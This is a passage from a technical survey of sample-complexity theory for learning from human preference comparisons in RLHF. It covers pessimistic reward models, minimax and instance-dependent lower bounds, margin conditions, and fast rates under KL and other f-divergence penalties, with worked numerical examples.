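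Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, and the subscripts $R$ and $P$ mark the quantities for the reward and transition models. The first term is the optimisation error, which is set to zero in the earlier theorems. The other two shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so the number of trajectory pairs needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. Wang and Zhou say that APPO, a tractable method from 2025, needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ pairs.

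They describe the result as a guarantee under single-policy coverage, but the bound also contains $M_P$, which measures how well the data cover the policies that the algorithm passes through. The assumptions do not keep $M_P$ small, so the bound still depends on the learned policy through the transition model, and pessimism was meant to remove that dependence. This would not matter for a language model, where the next state is the text so far plus the new token and there are no transitions to learn. The theorem also assumes that each search for the worst-case models succeeds exactly, and it sets the penalty weights using coverage coefficients that a developer cannot compute.

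Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, apply the idea to language models. They start from an ordinary reward model and fine-tune it to solve

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big[V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+w\,\ell(r),$$

where $V_r$ is the value under reward $r$, $\ell(r)$ is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons and $w$ is a weight. The maximum runs over best-of-N policies only, which makes the inner problem easy, because the best such policy for a reward $r$ is the one that uses $r$ itself to pick the winner. Each training step draws responses in this way, lowers the score of the winners relative to responses from the reference policy, and keeps the reward model accurate on the labelled pairs.

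Their theorem compares the result with any best-of-N policy $\pi$ that the data cover. For rewards between $-R$ and $R$, and with $\mathcal N$ now a covering number (a similar count of approximating functions),

$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C(\pi)^2+1)}{4}\sqrt{\frac{6\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}} .$$

This is weaker than a bound on the full suboptimality gap, since the best policy overall may not be a best-of-N policy. Coverage appears squared because the weight $w$ doesn't depend on $C(\pi)$. The exponential factor has the same role as $1/\gamma$ and is about 174 when the rewards span a range of 5. The order of the minimum and maximum is also the reverse of the order in the pessimistic MLE. The two orders are only guaranteed to agree under conditions such as convexity, which neural reward models do not satisfy.

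Xu and colleagues tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, with a one-billion-parameter model as both policy and reward model. Another language model judged whether each summary beat one written by a person. The table gives the win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO without a KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
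| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward collapsed, as expected from the third term of the split, but training on the pessimistic reward did not. The pessimistic policy was good despite being far from the reference, so distance from the reference is not harmful in itself. Best-of-64 sampling also improved, from 32.0% to 39.2%. The second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and its true reward was known. On this task, the pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty.

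On summarisation, though, the pessimistic reward beat the standard ordinary reward with a KL penalty by only 0.6 points, which is too little to show an advantage. Zhu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that penalties for straying from the original model act as a rough form of pessimism, since they keep the policy near responses that the data cover. The summarisation results fit that view, but they do not test the theorem's rate, because Xu and colleagues took the weight $w$ from earlier experimental practice rather than from the formula in their theorem.

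## Lower bounds, and faster rates when the best response is clearly better

When the reward range is fixed, the pessimistic MLE has a suboptimality gap of at most order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, where $\Lambda$ bounds the coverage term of the optimal policy. Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues (2023) is a minimax lower bound of the same order. It concerns all problems whose coverage term, computed with $v=0$ and $\lambda=0$, is at most $\Lambda$. If $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge 2$ and $n$ is at least of order $d\Lambda^2$, then for some choice of features and some constant $c$, every method has an expected gap of at least

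$$c\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

on at least one problem in the class.

### Problems that produce nearly the same labels

The proof uses $d/3$ equally likely prompts with three responses each. Annotators compare response 3 with the other two but never compare responses 1 and 2 directly.

| Response | True reward | Share of the prompt's comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/d or 1/d + 2Δ | 2/Λ², all with response 3 |
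| 2 | 1/d + Δ | 1 − 2/Λ², all with response 3 |
| 3 | 0 | all of them |

Response 1 is therefore either better or worse than response 2 by $\Delta$. Making this choice separately for each prompt gives $2^{d/3}$ possible problems, and a method has to infer the correct one from the labels. Only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons helps with this, so poorer coverage makes the task harder.

Zhu and colleagues set $\Delta=\Lambda\sqrt{d/(3n)}$, which is just small enough to keep the problems hard to tell apart. For example, with $d=30$, $\Lambda=2$ and 4 million comparisons, there are ten prompts and $\Delta$ is about 0.0032. For each prompt, annotators make 200,000 comparisons between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 wins with probability 0.5083 if it is worse than response 2, and 0.5099 if it is better. The standard error of the observed win rate is 0.0011, so even the best method picks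 the wrong response about 24% of the time, averaged over the problems. It loses $\Delta$ each time it does.

The printed proof needs more data than the theorem's conditions require. It requires $\Delta<1/(6d)$ so that the weight vector has length at most 1, which means $n$ must exceed $12d^3\Lambda^2$. With $d=4{,}096$ and $\Lambda=2$, that is 3.3 trillion comparisons. Keeping the length at most 1 actually needs only about 110 million, still far more than the 100,000 in the earlier example.

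### What the match leaves out

Zhu and colleagues call the pessimistic MLE minimax-optimal up to constant factors, which is right for the dependence on $n$, $d$ and $\Lambda$. But the lower-bound construction fixes the bounds on the features and weights, and therefore the curvature constant $\gamma$. As a result, the lower bound has no factor matching the upper bound's $1/\gamma$, which grows exponentially with the reward range.

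A small change to the construction shows that some dependence on the reward range is unavoidable. Suppose responses 1 and 2 both gain $R$ units of reward. They now beat response 3 almost every time, so each label gives less information about which of them is better. Repeating the calculation multiplies the lower bound by $1/\sqrt{4\sigma'(R)}$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. For $R=5$, the lower bound grows by a factor of 6, while the upper bound grows by a factor of 38 when $\sigma'(5)$ replaces a slope of 1/4. The true factor could be anywhere between the two.

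Other lower bounds deal with coverage. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proved that some form of single-policy coverage is also necessary for general reward classes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a minimax lower bound, with explicit dependence on coverage and dimension, for all methods that rely on comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. Foster and colleagues (2025) and Xie and colleagues (2025) proved lower bounds using a reference policy that almost never produces the better of two responses. A learner then needs roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient, which is exponentially large in $1/\beta$, to find a reward-maximising policy. These two bounds don't give a rate for the error once the learner has that many samples, as *Coverage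 Improvement* points out.

### Why a fixed problem can be easier

In Theorem 3.10, $\Delta$ depends on $n$. Each time the dataset quadruples, the proof uses a new set of problems in which the reward difference between the best two responses is half as large, so the best method's error rate stays the same. But a developer faces one problem, and its reward differences don't shrink as annotators label more data. If $\Delta$ stays at 0.0032 in the example above, the error rate falls from 24% at 4 million comparisons to 8% at 16 million and 0.2% at 64 million.

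The same method can have a worst-case rate of $1/\sqrt n$ and an exponential instance-dependent rate. The worst-case rate describes the hardest problem at each $n$, whereas the instance-dependent rate describes a fixed problem as $n$ grows.

### RL-LOW

Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, proved the first instance-dependent bounds for this setting, and the paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in 2026. They assume linear rewards between $-R$ and $R$, finitely many prompts and responses, and a unique best response to each prompt. Their algorithm, RL-LOW (reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights), has five steps:

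1. For every pair of responses that annotators compared, compute the share of comparisons that the first response won.
2. Clip this win rate to between $\sigma(-2R)$ and $\sigma(2R)$, the range that the reward bound allows.
3. Take the log odds of the clipped rate, which estimate the pair's reward difference.
4. For any two responses to the same prompt, write their feature difference as a weighted sum of the feature differences of compared pairs. Many weightings usually work, so choose the one that minimises $\sum_p w_p^2/N_p$, where $w_p$ is the weight on pair $p$ and $N_p$ is its share of the comparisons. This sum is a proxy for the variance of the resulting estimate.
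5. Apply the same weights to the log odds to estimate the reward difference between the two responses, and return the response that does at least as well as every other.

The weights in step 4 have a closed form, and it implies that RL-LOW is a least-squares regression in disguise. With $u_p$ for the feature difference of pair $p$ and $\ell_p$ for its clipped log odds, the algorithm fits

$$\tilde\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_p N_p\,\big(\theta^\top u_p-\ell_p\big)^2$$

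and acts greedily on the result. It doesn't use pessimism at all. Instead, Chen and Tan require the compared pairs to determine the reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt. Without this condition, they show, one can always find a second problem with identical label probabilities on which the first problem's best response is no longer best, so no method can succeed on both. A pessimistic policy can still do well on whichever of the two has a covered best response.

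For a response $y$ to prompt $x$, let $\Delta(x,y)$ be the amount by which its true reward falls short of the best. The hardness of a problem is

$$H=\max_{x,\;y\neq\pi^\star(x)}\frac{\big\|\phi(x,\pi^\star(x))-\phi(x,y)\big\|^2_{\Sigma^{-1}}}{\Delta(x,y)^2}.$$

(This $H$ has nothing to do with the horizon in multi-step problems.) The numerator, divided by $n$, is roughly the variance of the estimated reward difference, so a response is hard to rule out if the data say little about it or if it is nearly as good as the best. For all sufficiently large $n$, the expected suboptimality gap satisfies

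$$\mathbb E\big[V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\big]\le\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n}{C_{\mathrm{up}}H}\Big),$$

where $C_{\mathrm{up}}$ depends only on $R$. Reaching a small gap $\varepsilon$ thus takes on the order of $H\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, where the worst-case rate requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The four-response problem from the previous section shows how the two parts of $H$ trade off. Suppose annotators compare responses 2 and 3 in 1% of cases instead of just once, and responses 1 and 2 in the other 99%. Response 4 is best.

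| Response | Shortfall Δ | Numerator | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 101 | 83 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 101 |

Responses 1 and 3 are about equally hard to rule out. Response 1 is much worse than response 4, but only 1% of the data helps to show it. Almost all the data helps to compare response 3 with response 4, but the difference between them is only a tenth as large.

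### How closely the two bounds match

Chen and Tan also prove an instance-dependent lower bound. They change the weights $\theta^\star$ as little as possible, measured by the effect on the labels, until the hardest response to rule out beats the former best response by its old shortfall. The KL divergence between the label distributions of the two problems is then at most a constant times $n/H$. No method can distinguish them reliably with fewer than about $H$ comparisons, and for large $n$ its expected gaps on the two problems add up to at least

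$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n}{C_{\mathrm{lo}}H}\Big).$$

The hardness of the second problem is between $H$ and $8H$. The bound has to involve two problems because a method that ignores the data and always returns the first problem's best response has no gap on that problem.

The exponent is therefore proportional to $n/H$ in both the upper and lower bounds. Chen and Tan conclude that, for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, no method can achieve an exponent of order $n/H^{1-\epsilon}$ on every problem. The proof only covers problems in which one response has a ratio at least four times that of any other. Such problems exist at every hardness $H$, but the example in the table is not one of them.

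The constants match much less well. A lemma in the proof of the upper bound contains the factor $(1+e^{2R})^4$, which is about 500 million for rewards between −2.5 and 2.5. The corresponding factor in the lower bound's exponent is $e^{2R}$, or about 150. Much of the difference is probably slack, since the large-sample variance of the log odds grows only like $e^{2R}$. Both bounds also hold only for "sufficiently large" $n$, without a stated threshold, so neither is non-asymptotic in the sense used here. Chen and Tan also prove a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ that holds for every $n\ge1$, but it adds up a term for each suboptimal response, so it becomes very large when there are many responses.

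An exponential rate can also take effect only after so many comparisons that it no longer matters. Adding a fifth response to the example, with features $(-0.099,0,0)$ and reward 0.099, raises $H$ from 101 to about 2 million, even though this response is only 0.001 worse than the best one. With far fewer than 2 million comparisons, a method may well choose the fifth response over the best one, but its suboptimality is then only 0.001. A paraphrase of the best response is less of a problem if its features are also nearly identical, because the numerator of $H$ then shrinks along with $\Delta$.

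RL-LOW is a poor fit for typical language-model data in another way. In the theorem, the number of comparisons of each pair grows with $n$, so the win rates become accurate. But annotators usually compare a given pair of responses only once, so its win rate is 0 or 1. With rewards between −2.5 and 2.5, clipping turns these into log odds of −5 and 5. On average, a true reward difference of 1 gives an estimate of 2.3, and a difference of 3 gives 4.5. Adding more pairs that are each compared once would not remove the distortion. The MLE doesn't have this problem because it never computes a win rate for individual pairs.

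Chen and Tan's simulations used two prompts, ten responses to each and five features. Over 200 runs, RL-LOW did worse than the pessimistic MLE on small datasets and better once $n$ passed about 150. But the simulations compared all pairs equally often, which is when pessimism helps least, and did not include the plain MLE. So RL-LOW's advantage may come from dropping the pessimistic penalty rather than from its weights.

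Ordinary greedy methods can also converge exponentially. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that if the compared responses come from the reference policy and the reward model fits the data as well as its class allows, the greedy policy has an expected suboptimality gap of at most

$$2\,\Delta_{\max}N_0\,e^{-c_0n}$$

for every $n\ge1$ and every true model in a fixed class. Here $\Delta_{\max}$ bounds the possible loss, and $N_0$ and $c_0$ depend on the class. This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.10, because a class that contained its hard problems for every $n$ could not have a single positive $c_0$. Nor does it contradict the example in which the plain MLE fails, where the crucial pair has one comparison however large the dataset is.

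### When few prompts have nearly tied responses

With many prompts, a few near-ties are likely, and $H$ depends entirely on the worst one. A margin condition instead limits how common they are. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, assume that annotators prefer the best response by a clear majority on most prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies that

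$$P_x\big(\text{best reward}-\text{second-best reward}\le t\big)\;\le\;c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

for a margin parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1/2$, the share of prompts with a difference below $t$ is at most proportional to $t$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0 the condition becomes empty, and as it approaches 1, near-ties disappear.

Let $e^2$ be the squared error of the fitted reward, summed over responses and averaged over prompts. Luo and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's suboptimality gap is at most of order $(e^2)^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$. They then bound $e^2$ for a neural network trained by maximum likelihood. If the true reward has smoothness $s$ (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives) and the network has $k$ inputs, the gap is at most of order

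$$n^{-\frac{s}{(k+2s)(3-2\alpha)}}$$

up to logarithmic factors.

A standard argument improves the exponent. The loss on a prompt is at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of the vector of reward errors, so the mean squared loss is at most $2e^2$. For any threshold $t$, prompts with a positive loss of at most $t$ must have a near-tie, so they contribute at most $t\cdot c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$ to the gap. Prompts with a larger loss contribute at most $2e^2/t$. Choosing $t$ to balance the two gives a bound of order $(e^2)^{1/(2-\alpha)}$, which is better for every $\alpha<1$. This replaces $3-2\alpha$ with $2-\alpha$ in the rate above.

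For ten inputs and smoothness 2, the table shows how many times larger the dataset must be to halve the bound, ignoring logarithms.

| Margin parameter α | Luo and colleagues' exponent | Exponent from the threshold argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no condition) | 2.1 million | 16,384 |
| 1/2 | 16,384 | 1,448 |
| Close to 1 | 128 | 128 |

A clear margin therefore helps a lot, but the rates are still slow because the network has to learn an arbitrary smooth function. With thousands of inputs, they would be too slow to be useful unless the reward had a much simpler structure. For a linear reward with good coverage, $e^2$ is of order $d/n$, and the threshold argument gives a gap of order $(d/n)^{1/(2-\alpha)}$. This ranges from $\sqrt{d/n}$ without a margin to nearly $d/n$ with a strong one. The argument cannot give an exponential rate because it uses only the average squared error, not how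 rarely large errors occur.

Luo and colleagues also trained networks on 16,384 simulated comparisons with two possible responses. They replaced the true win probability with a random value between 0.4 and 0.6 for between 10% and 80% of the comparisons. The gap rose with the share of ambiguous labels. This result supports filtering out bad labels, but it doesn't test the margin condition. Under that condition, ambiguous labels come from responses of nearly equal quality, so choosing the worse response loses little reward. In the experiment, the true rewards stayed the same, so the altered labels were misleading.

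The condition is also doubtful for language models. A model can usually rephrase its best answer without making it noticeably worse, so the best two responses are nearly tied on almost every prompt and $\alpha$ is close to 0. Grouping paraphrases would avoid this, but the theorem for neural networks also assumes a fixed, finite set of responses with enough comparisons to link them all, and open-ended text doesn't provide that.

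## Why a KL penalty gives 1/n rates

A greedy policy gives all its probability to one response, so when two responses are nearly tied, a small reward error can make it pick the wrong one. A policy trained with a KL penalty divides its probability between nearly tied responses, so a small error only shifts the proportions. As a result, the regularised gap falls like $1/n$ at a fixed $\beta$, while the suboptimality gap can fall as slowly as $1/\sqrt n$.

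### From reward error to regularised gap

Suppose training finds the exact optimum for the fitted reward, $\hat\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_{\hat\theta}/\beta)$, and let $e=r_{\hat\theta}-r^\star$ be the reward error, as before. Then $\hat\pi\propto\pi^\star_\beta\exp(e/\beta)$, so the learned policy is the optimal policy tilted by the error.

The regularised gap equals $\beta\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star_\beta)]$. To find its size, tilt the optimal policy gradually. Let $\pi_t\propto\pi^\star_\beta\exp(te/\beta)$, which is $\pi^\star_\beta$ at $t=0$ and $\hat\pi$ at $t=1$. The derivative of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi^\star_\beta)$ with respect to $t$ is $t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)/\beta$, where the variance is over responses to the same prompt. Integrating gives

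$$V_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-V_\beta(\hat\pi)=\frac1\beta\int_0^1 t\;\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)\big]\,dt\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^\star_\beta}(e)\big].$$

The approximation is good when the errors are small compared with $\beta$. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt has no variance, so the constants that comparisons can't identify drop out.

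In the earlier example, the reference policy produces two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. Overestimating the reward of the better response by 0.2 raises its probability from 0.731 to 0.769 and lowers the regularised value by 0.0037. Overestimating it by 0.1 lowers the value by 0.00095, about a quarter as much. The loss is quadratic because $\pi^\star_\beta$ is at a smooth maximum, where moving a little probability from one response to the other does not change the regularised value to first order. Without the penalty, the best policy is at a corner of the set of policies, and the loss there is proportional to the probability moved.

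Zhao and colleagues based their 2024 analysis on a lemma of this kind, which states that the gap equals $1/\beta$ times the variance of the error under some policy on the path. The printed equality omits a factor of $t$, so for small errors its right-hand side is about twice the true gap, but the upper bound they derive from it is correct. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives a version that uses only the variance under the learned policy. If the errors on a prompt differ by at most $\beta$ between responses, the gap on that prompt is at most $\tfrac34\mathrm{Var}_{\hat\pi}(e)/\beta$.

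Now suppose the reward is linear and annotators compare pairs of independent samples from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The variance of $e$ under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is then half of $\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_\Sigma^2$, apart from sampling error in $\Sigma$. Let $\kappa$ be a coverage factor such that the variance of the error under every $\pi_t$ is at most $\kappa$ times its variance under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The regularised gap is at most $\kappa\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_\Sigma^2/(4\beta)$, and the error bound for the MLE makes this

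$$V_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta)-V_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\kappa\,d}{\beta\,\gamma^2\,n},$$

up to a numerical constant and the contribution of $\delta$.

### Where the fast rate begins

Earlier analyses of the same objective reached only $1/\sqrt n$. As Zhao and colleagues explain, those analyses relied on the same three-term split as the unregularised theory, which leaves reward errors of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. That argument is still valid, and it gives the better bound when data are scarce. With $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ set to 1, the two together give

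$$\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac dn},\;\frac{d}{\beta n}\right\}.$$

Both terms equal $\beta$ at $n=d/\beta^2$. For $d=10$, the fast rate begins at 1,000 comparisons if $\beta=0.1$ and at 100,000 if $\beta=0.01$.

No method can improve on this in the worst case, and a calculation that Liu uses for multi-step problems shows why. Suppose the reference policy produces two responses equally often, and the first is either better or worse than the second by $\Delta$. Whatever probability the learned policy gives the first response, its regularised gaps on the two problems add up to at least

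$$2\beta\log\cosh\frac{\Delta}{2\beta}.$$

A policy that gives each response probability 1/2 attains this minimum. The sum is about $\Delta^2/(4\beta)$ when $\Delta$ is much smaller than $\beta$, and about $\Delta$ when $\Delta$ is much larger than $\beta$. With $d$ such prompts and $n$ comparisons spread evenly over them, no method can reliably distinguish rewards that differ by about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Substituting $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $\Delta$ gives the two terms above, up to constants.

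For comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, Zhao and colleagues proved in 2024 that if $\beta<1/4$ and $\varepsilon<1/256$, every method needs at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{\log\mathcal N}{\beta\varepsilon},\;\frac{\log\mathcal N}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

comparisons to guarantee a regularised gap of $\varepsilon$, where $\mathcal N$ is the covering number of the reward class. The theorem allows the coverage coefficient of the hard problem to be as large as order $\mathcal N$. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) uses this theorem as the non-private baseline for a lower bound under differential privacy.

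Liu's simulations show both rates in a small problem where one decision determines how long a process keeps earning reward. With an effective horizon of $H=40$ steps and $N$ samples per state-action pair, theory predicts a worst-case regularised gap of order $\min\{\sqrt{H^3/N},\,H^3/(\beta N)\}$. Across four values of $\beta$ and sample sizes from 100 to 30 million, the measured gap stayed within a factor of 3.6 of that formula, and its slope changed where the formula predicts.

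The simulations contain no preference data. The learner knows the rewards and estimates only the transition probabilities, which a simulator lets it sample for every state and action equally often. This is good evidence for the quadratic argument, but it tests neither reward models nor uneven coverage. (Liu also works out the limiting distribution of the gap in this setting.)

A strong penalty also keeps the regularised gap small without any data. If rewards lie in a range of length $R$, the untrained reference policy has a regularised gap of at most $R^2/(8\beta)$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=1$, this limit is 0.125, so a bound at that $\beta$ is useful only if it is well below 0.125.

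### Covering the policies on the path

The factor $\kappa$ involves every $\pi_t$, and these policies depend on the fitted reward, so the first analyses assumed that the data cover all responses. Zhao and colleagues define a coefficient $D^2$ as the largest possible ratio of the squared reward error on any single response to the average squared error on the data. For comparison data, they first subtract a function of the prompt from the error. With linear rewards and well-chosen data, $D^2$ can be of order $d$.

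Their algorithm avoids multiplying the whole bound by $D^2$ by collecting comparisons in two stages. The first stage samples responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ until the fitted reward is accurate to within $\beta$ on every response. The policy trained on that reward is then within a factor of $e^4\approx 55$ of every policy on the path. The second stage samples responses from this intermediate policy, so its data cover the path almost by construction. For rewards between 0 and $B$, the stages need on the order of

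$$\frac{D^2e^B\log\mathcal N}{\beta^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{e^B\log\mathcal N}{\beta\,\varepsilon}$$

comparisons. Only the second depends on $\varepsilon$. With $D^2=10$, $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, and leaving out the shared factor $e^B\log\mathcal N$, the total is 11,000, compared with 100,000 if $D^2$ multiplied the second term. The factor $e^B$ is about $1/\gamma$, so the KL penalty does not remove the exponential dependence on the reward range.

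They also give a version with "local" coverage, which replaces $D^2$ with the largest ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ among policies whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most $2B/\beta$. A bound on this ratio is a much stronger condition than it sounds. If a response has reference probability $10^{-20}$, a policy that gives it probability 0.1 can have a KL divergence of only 4.3, well within the limit of 20 for $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, but its ratio is $10^{19}$.

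### Single-policy coverage through pessimism

Overestimating a rare response's reward increases the regularised gap far more than underestimating it. Suppose every response to a prompt has true reward 0, and the fitted reward is right except on one response that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ produces once in 10,000 samples. At $\beta=0.1$, overestimating its reward by 1 raises its probability to 0.69 and gives a gap of 0.57. Underestimating it by 1 gives a gap of 0.00001.

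*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses this asymmetry to reach the $1/\varepsilon$ sample complexity under single-policy coverage. Its method subtracts from each fitted reward a penalty large enough to make the reward an underestimate, then trains on the result as usual. Each response has its own penalty, whereas the pessimistic MLE of Zhu and colleagues penalizes a whole policy, so the trained policy keeps its closed form.

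The proof needs one observation about the path. When $e\le 0$ everywhere, moving from $\pi^\star_\beta$ towards $\hat\pi$ takes probability away from the responses with the largest underestimates, which are also those with the largest squared errors. In symbols,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_t}[e^2]=\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(e^2,e)\le 0,$$

because $e^2$ decreases as a negative $e$ rises towards zero. The average squared error is therefore largest at $\pi^\star_\beta$, and the data have to cover only that policy. The resulting sample complexity is of order $D^2_\star\log\mathcal N/(\beta\varepsilon)$ for small $\varepsilon$, where $D^2_\star$ averages the coverage ratio over responses from $\pi^\star_\beta$ instead of taking its maximum.

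The main theorems assume the learner observes noisy rewards directly. An appendix extends the methods to Bradley-Terry comparisons, using a coverage measure adapted to pairs, and proves a similar $1/\varepsilon$ result.

A lower bound in the same paper shows that the required sample size must grow in proportion to coverage. For directly observed rewards between 0 and 1, some problems require on the order of $C^\star\log\mathcal N\,\min\{1/(\beta\varepsilon),\,1/\varepsilon^2\}$ samples, where $C^\star$ bounds the ratio $\pi^\star_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and can be any number from 2 to $e^{1/(4\beta)}$. The upper bound measures coverage by $D^2_\star$ and the lower bound by $C^\star$, and neither measure bounds the other up to a constant.

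The paper's experiments include linear problems with three reference policies, two of which mostly chose poor responses. Poorer coverage raised the regularised gap at every sample size, and the differences persisted as $n$ grew. On MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, the difference between two reference policies faded with more data. That comparison is a weak test, because both policies chose every digit at least 5% of the time and their coverage differed by at most a factor of about two.

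### Training directly on the maximum likelihood reward

Developers usually skip pessimism and train on the maximum likelihood reward with a KL penalty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a $1/\varepsilon$ sample complexity for this procedure in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They call it greedy sampling because it uses the fitted reward without a bonus or penalty for uncertainty. The trained policy is still random, unlike the greedy policy of the earlier sections.

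Their argument starts from the closed form. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that is optimal for some reward satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every policy that training could return, at the price of an exponential factor. Wu and colleagues describe this as single-policy coverage, whereas a later paper on forward KL penalties classes it as all-policy coverage. The assumption does name only one policy, but that policy is the reference rather than the optimum, and covering it implies covering all candidates. (Their definition uses the empirical distribution of the responses in the dataset. Read literally, it makes the coverage coefficient infinite whenever a possible response is missing, so the sampling distribution must be what they intend.)

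The paper's advance is that the ratio bound replaces a separate assumption about coverage of all responses. The paper presents the result as the first proof that greedy sampling is efficient for RLHF, but the two-stage method of 2024 also trained on the plain MLE.

For the Bradley-Terry model, the theorem requires

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{6\,e^{2/\beta+1}\,C_{\mathrm{ref}}\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{\beta\,\varepsilon},$$

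where $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the coverage coefficient of the reference policy and $\mathcal N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. A second theorem allows any win probability for each pair, including cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The target is then the equilibrium of a game between two policies, and the bound contains $e^{8/\beta}$. The last column of the table applies the Bradley-Terry theorem with $C_{\mathrm{ref}}=1$ and $\log(\mathcal N/\delta)=10$.

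| β | Bradley-Terry factor | General-preference factor | Comparisons for a regularised gap of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 2,981 | 120,000 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 8.9 million | 1.8 million |
| 0.2 | 60,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 billion |
| 0.1 | 1.3 billion | 6 × 10³⁴ | 79 trillion |

At $\beta=1$, the general-preference theorem needs about 95 million comparisons for the same target, since other constants multiply the exponential. Rewards with a range of 5 would require far more comparisons, because the exponents depend on the range divided by $\beta$.

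Part of the exponential is an artefact of the analysis. Changing from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the variance formula introduces only one factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so the Bradley-Terry factor can be reduced from $e^{2/\beta+1}$ to about $e^{1/\beta+1}$. At $\beta=0.1$ this cuts the required sample by a factor of 22,000. Some exponential must remain in the worst case, at least with observed rewards, because the lower bound above allows coverage up to $e^{1/(4\beta)}$, though this is only 12 at $\beta=0.1$. The pessimistic bound also becomes small whenever $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ covers the optimal policy well, whereas the greedy bound always contains the exponential.

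Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with six responses, collecting new comparisons during training. Greedy sampling learned at nearly the same rate as methods that add a bonus for uncertainty, with a slightly higher total loss. They used $\beta=1$, which keeps the probability a candidate policy gives any response within a factor of 2.72 of the reference policy's. The simulations therefore give little evidence about small $\beta$, where the theorem is weakest.

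### Other penalties

The KL penalty belongs to a family called f-divergences. A member of this family charges $\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(u)]$, where $u=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Expanding the regularised gap to second order gives, for small errors,

$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb E_x\sum_y w(x,y)\,e(x,y)^2,\qquad w=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{f''(u)} .$$

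The choice of penalty thus determines which reward errors matter. The table gives the weight $w$ for several penalties. Its last column uses the earlier example, in which the reference policy produces the better of two responses 1% of the time, the rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=0.1$.

| Penalty | f(u) | Weight w | Probability of the better response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL (also called reverse KL) | u log u | π | 0.996 |
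| Forward KL | −log u | πu | 0.90 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | π(1+u) | 0.99996 |
| Chi-squared | (u−1)²/2 | π_ref | 0.11 |
| KL plus chi-squared | u log u + (u−1)² | π/(1+2u) | 0.05 |

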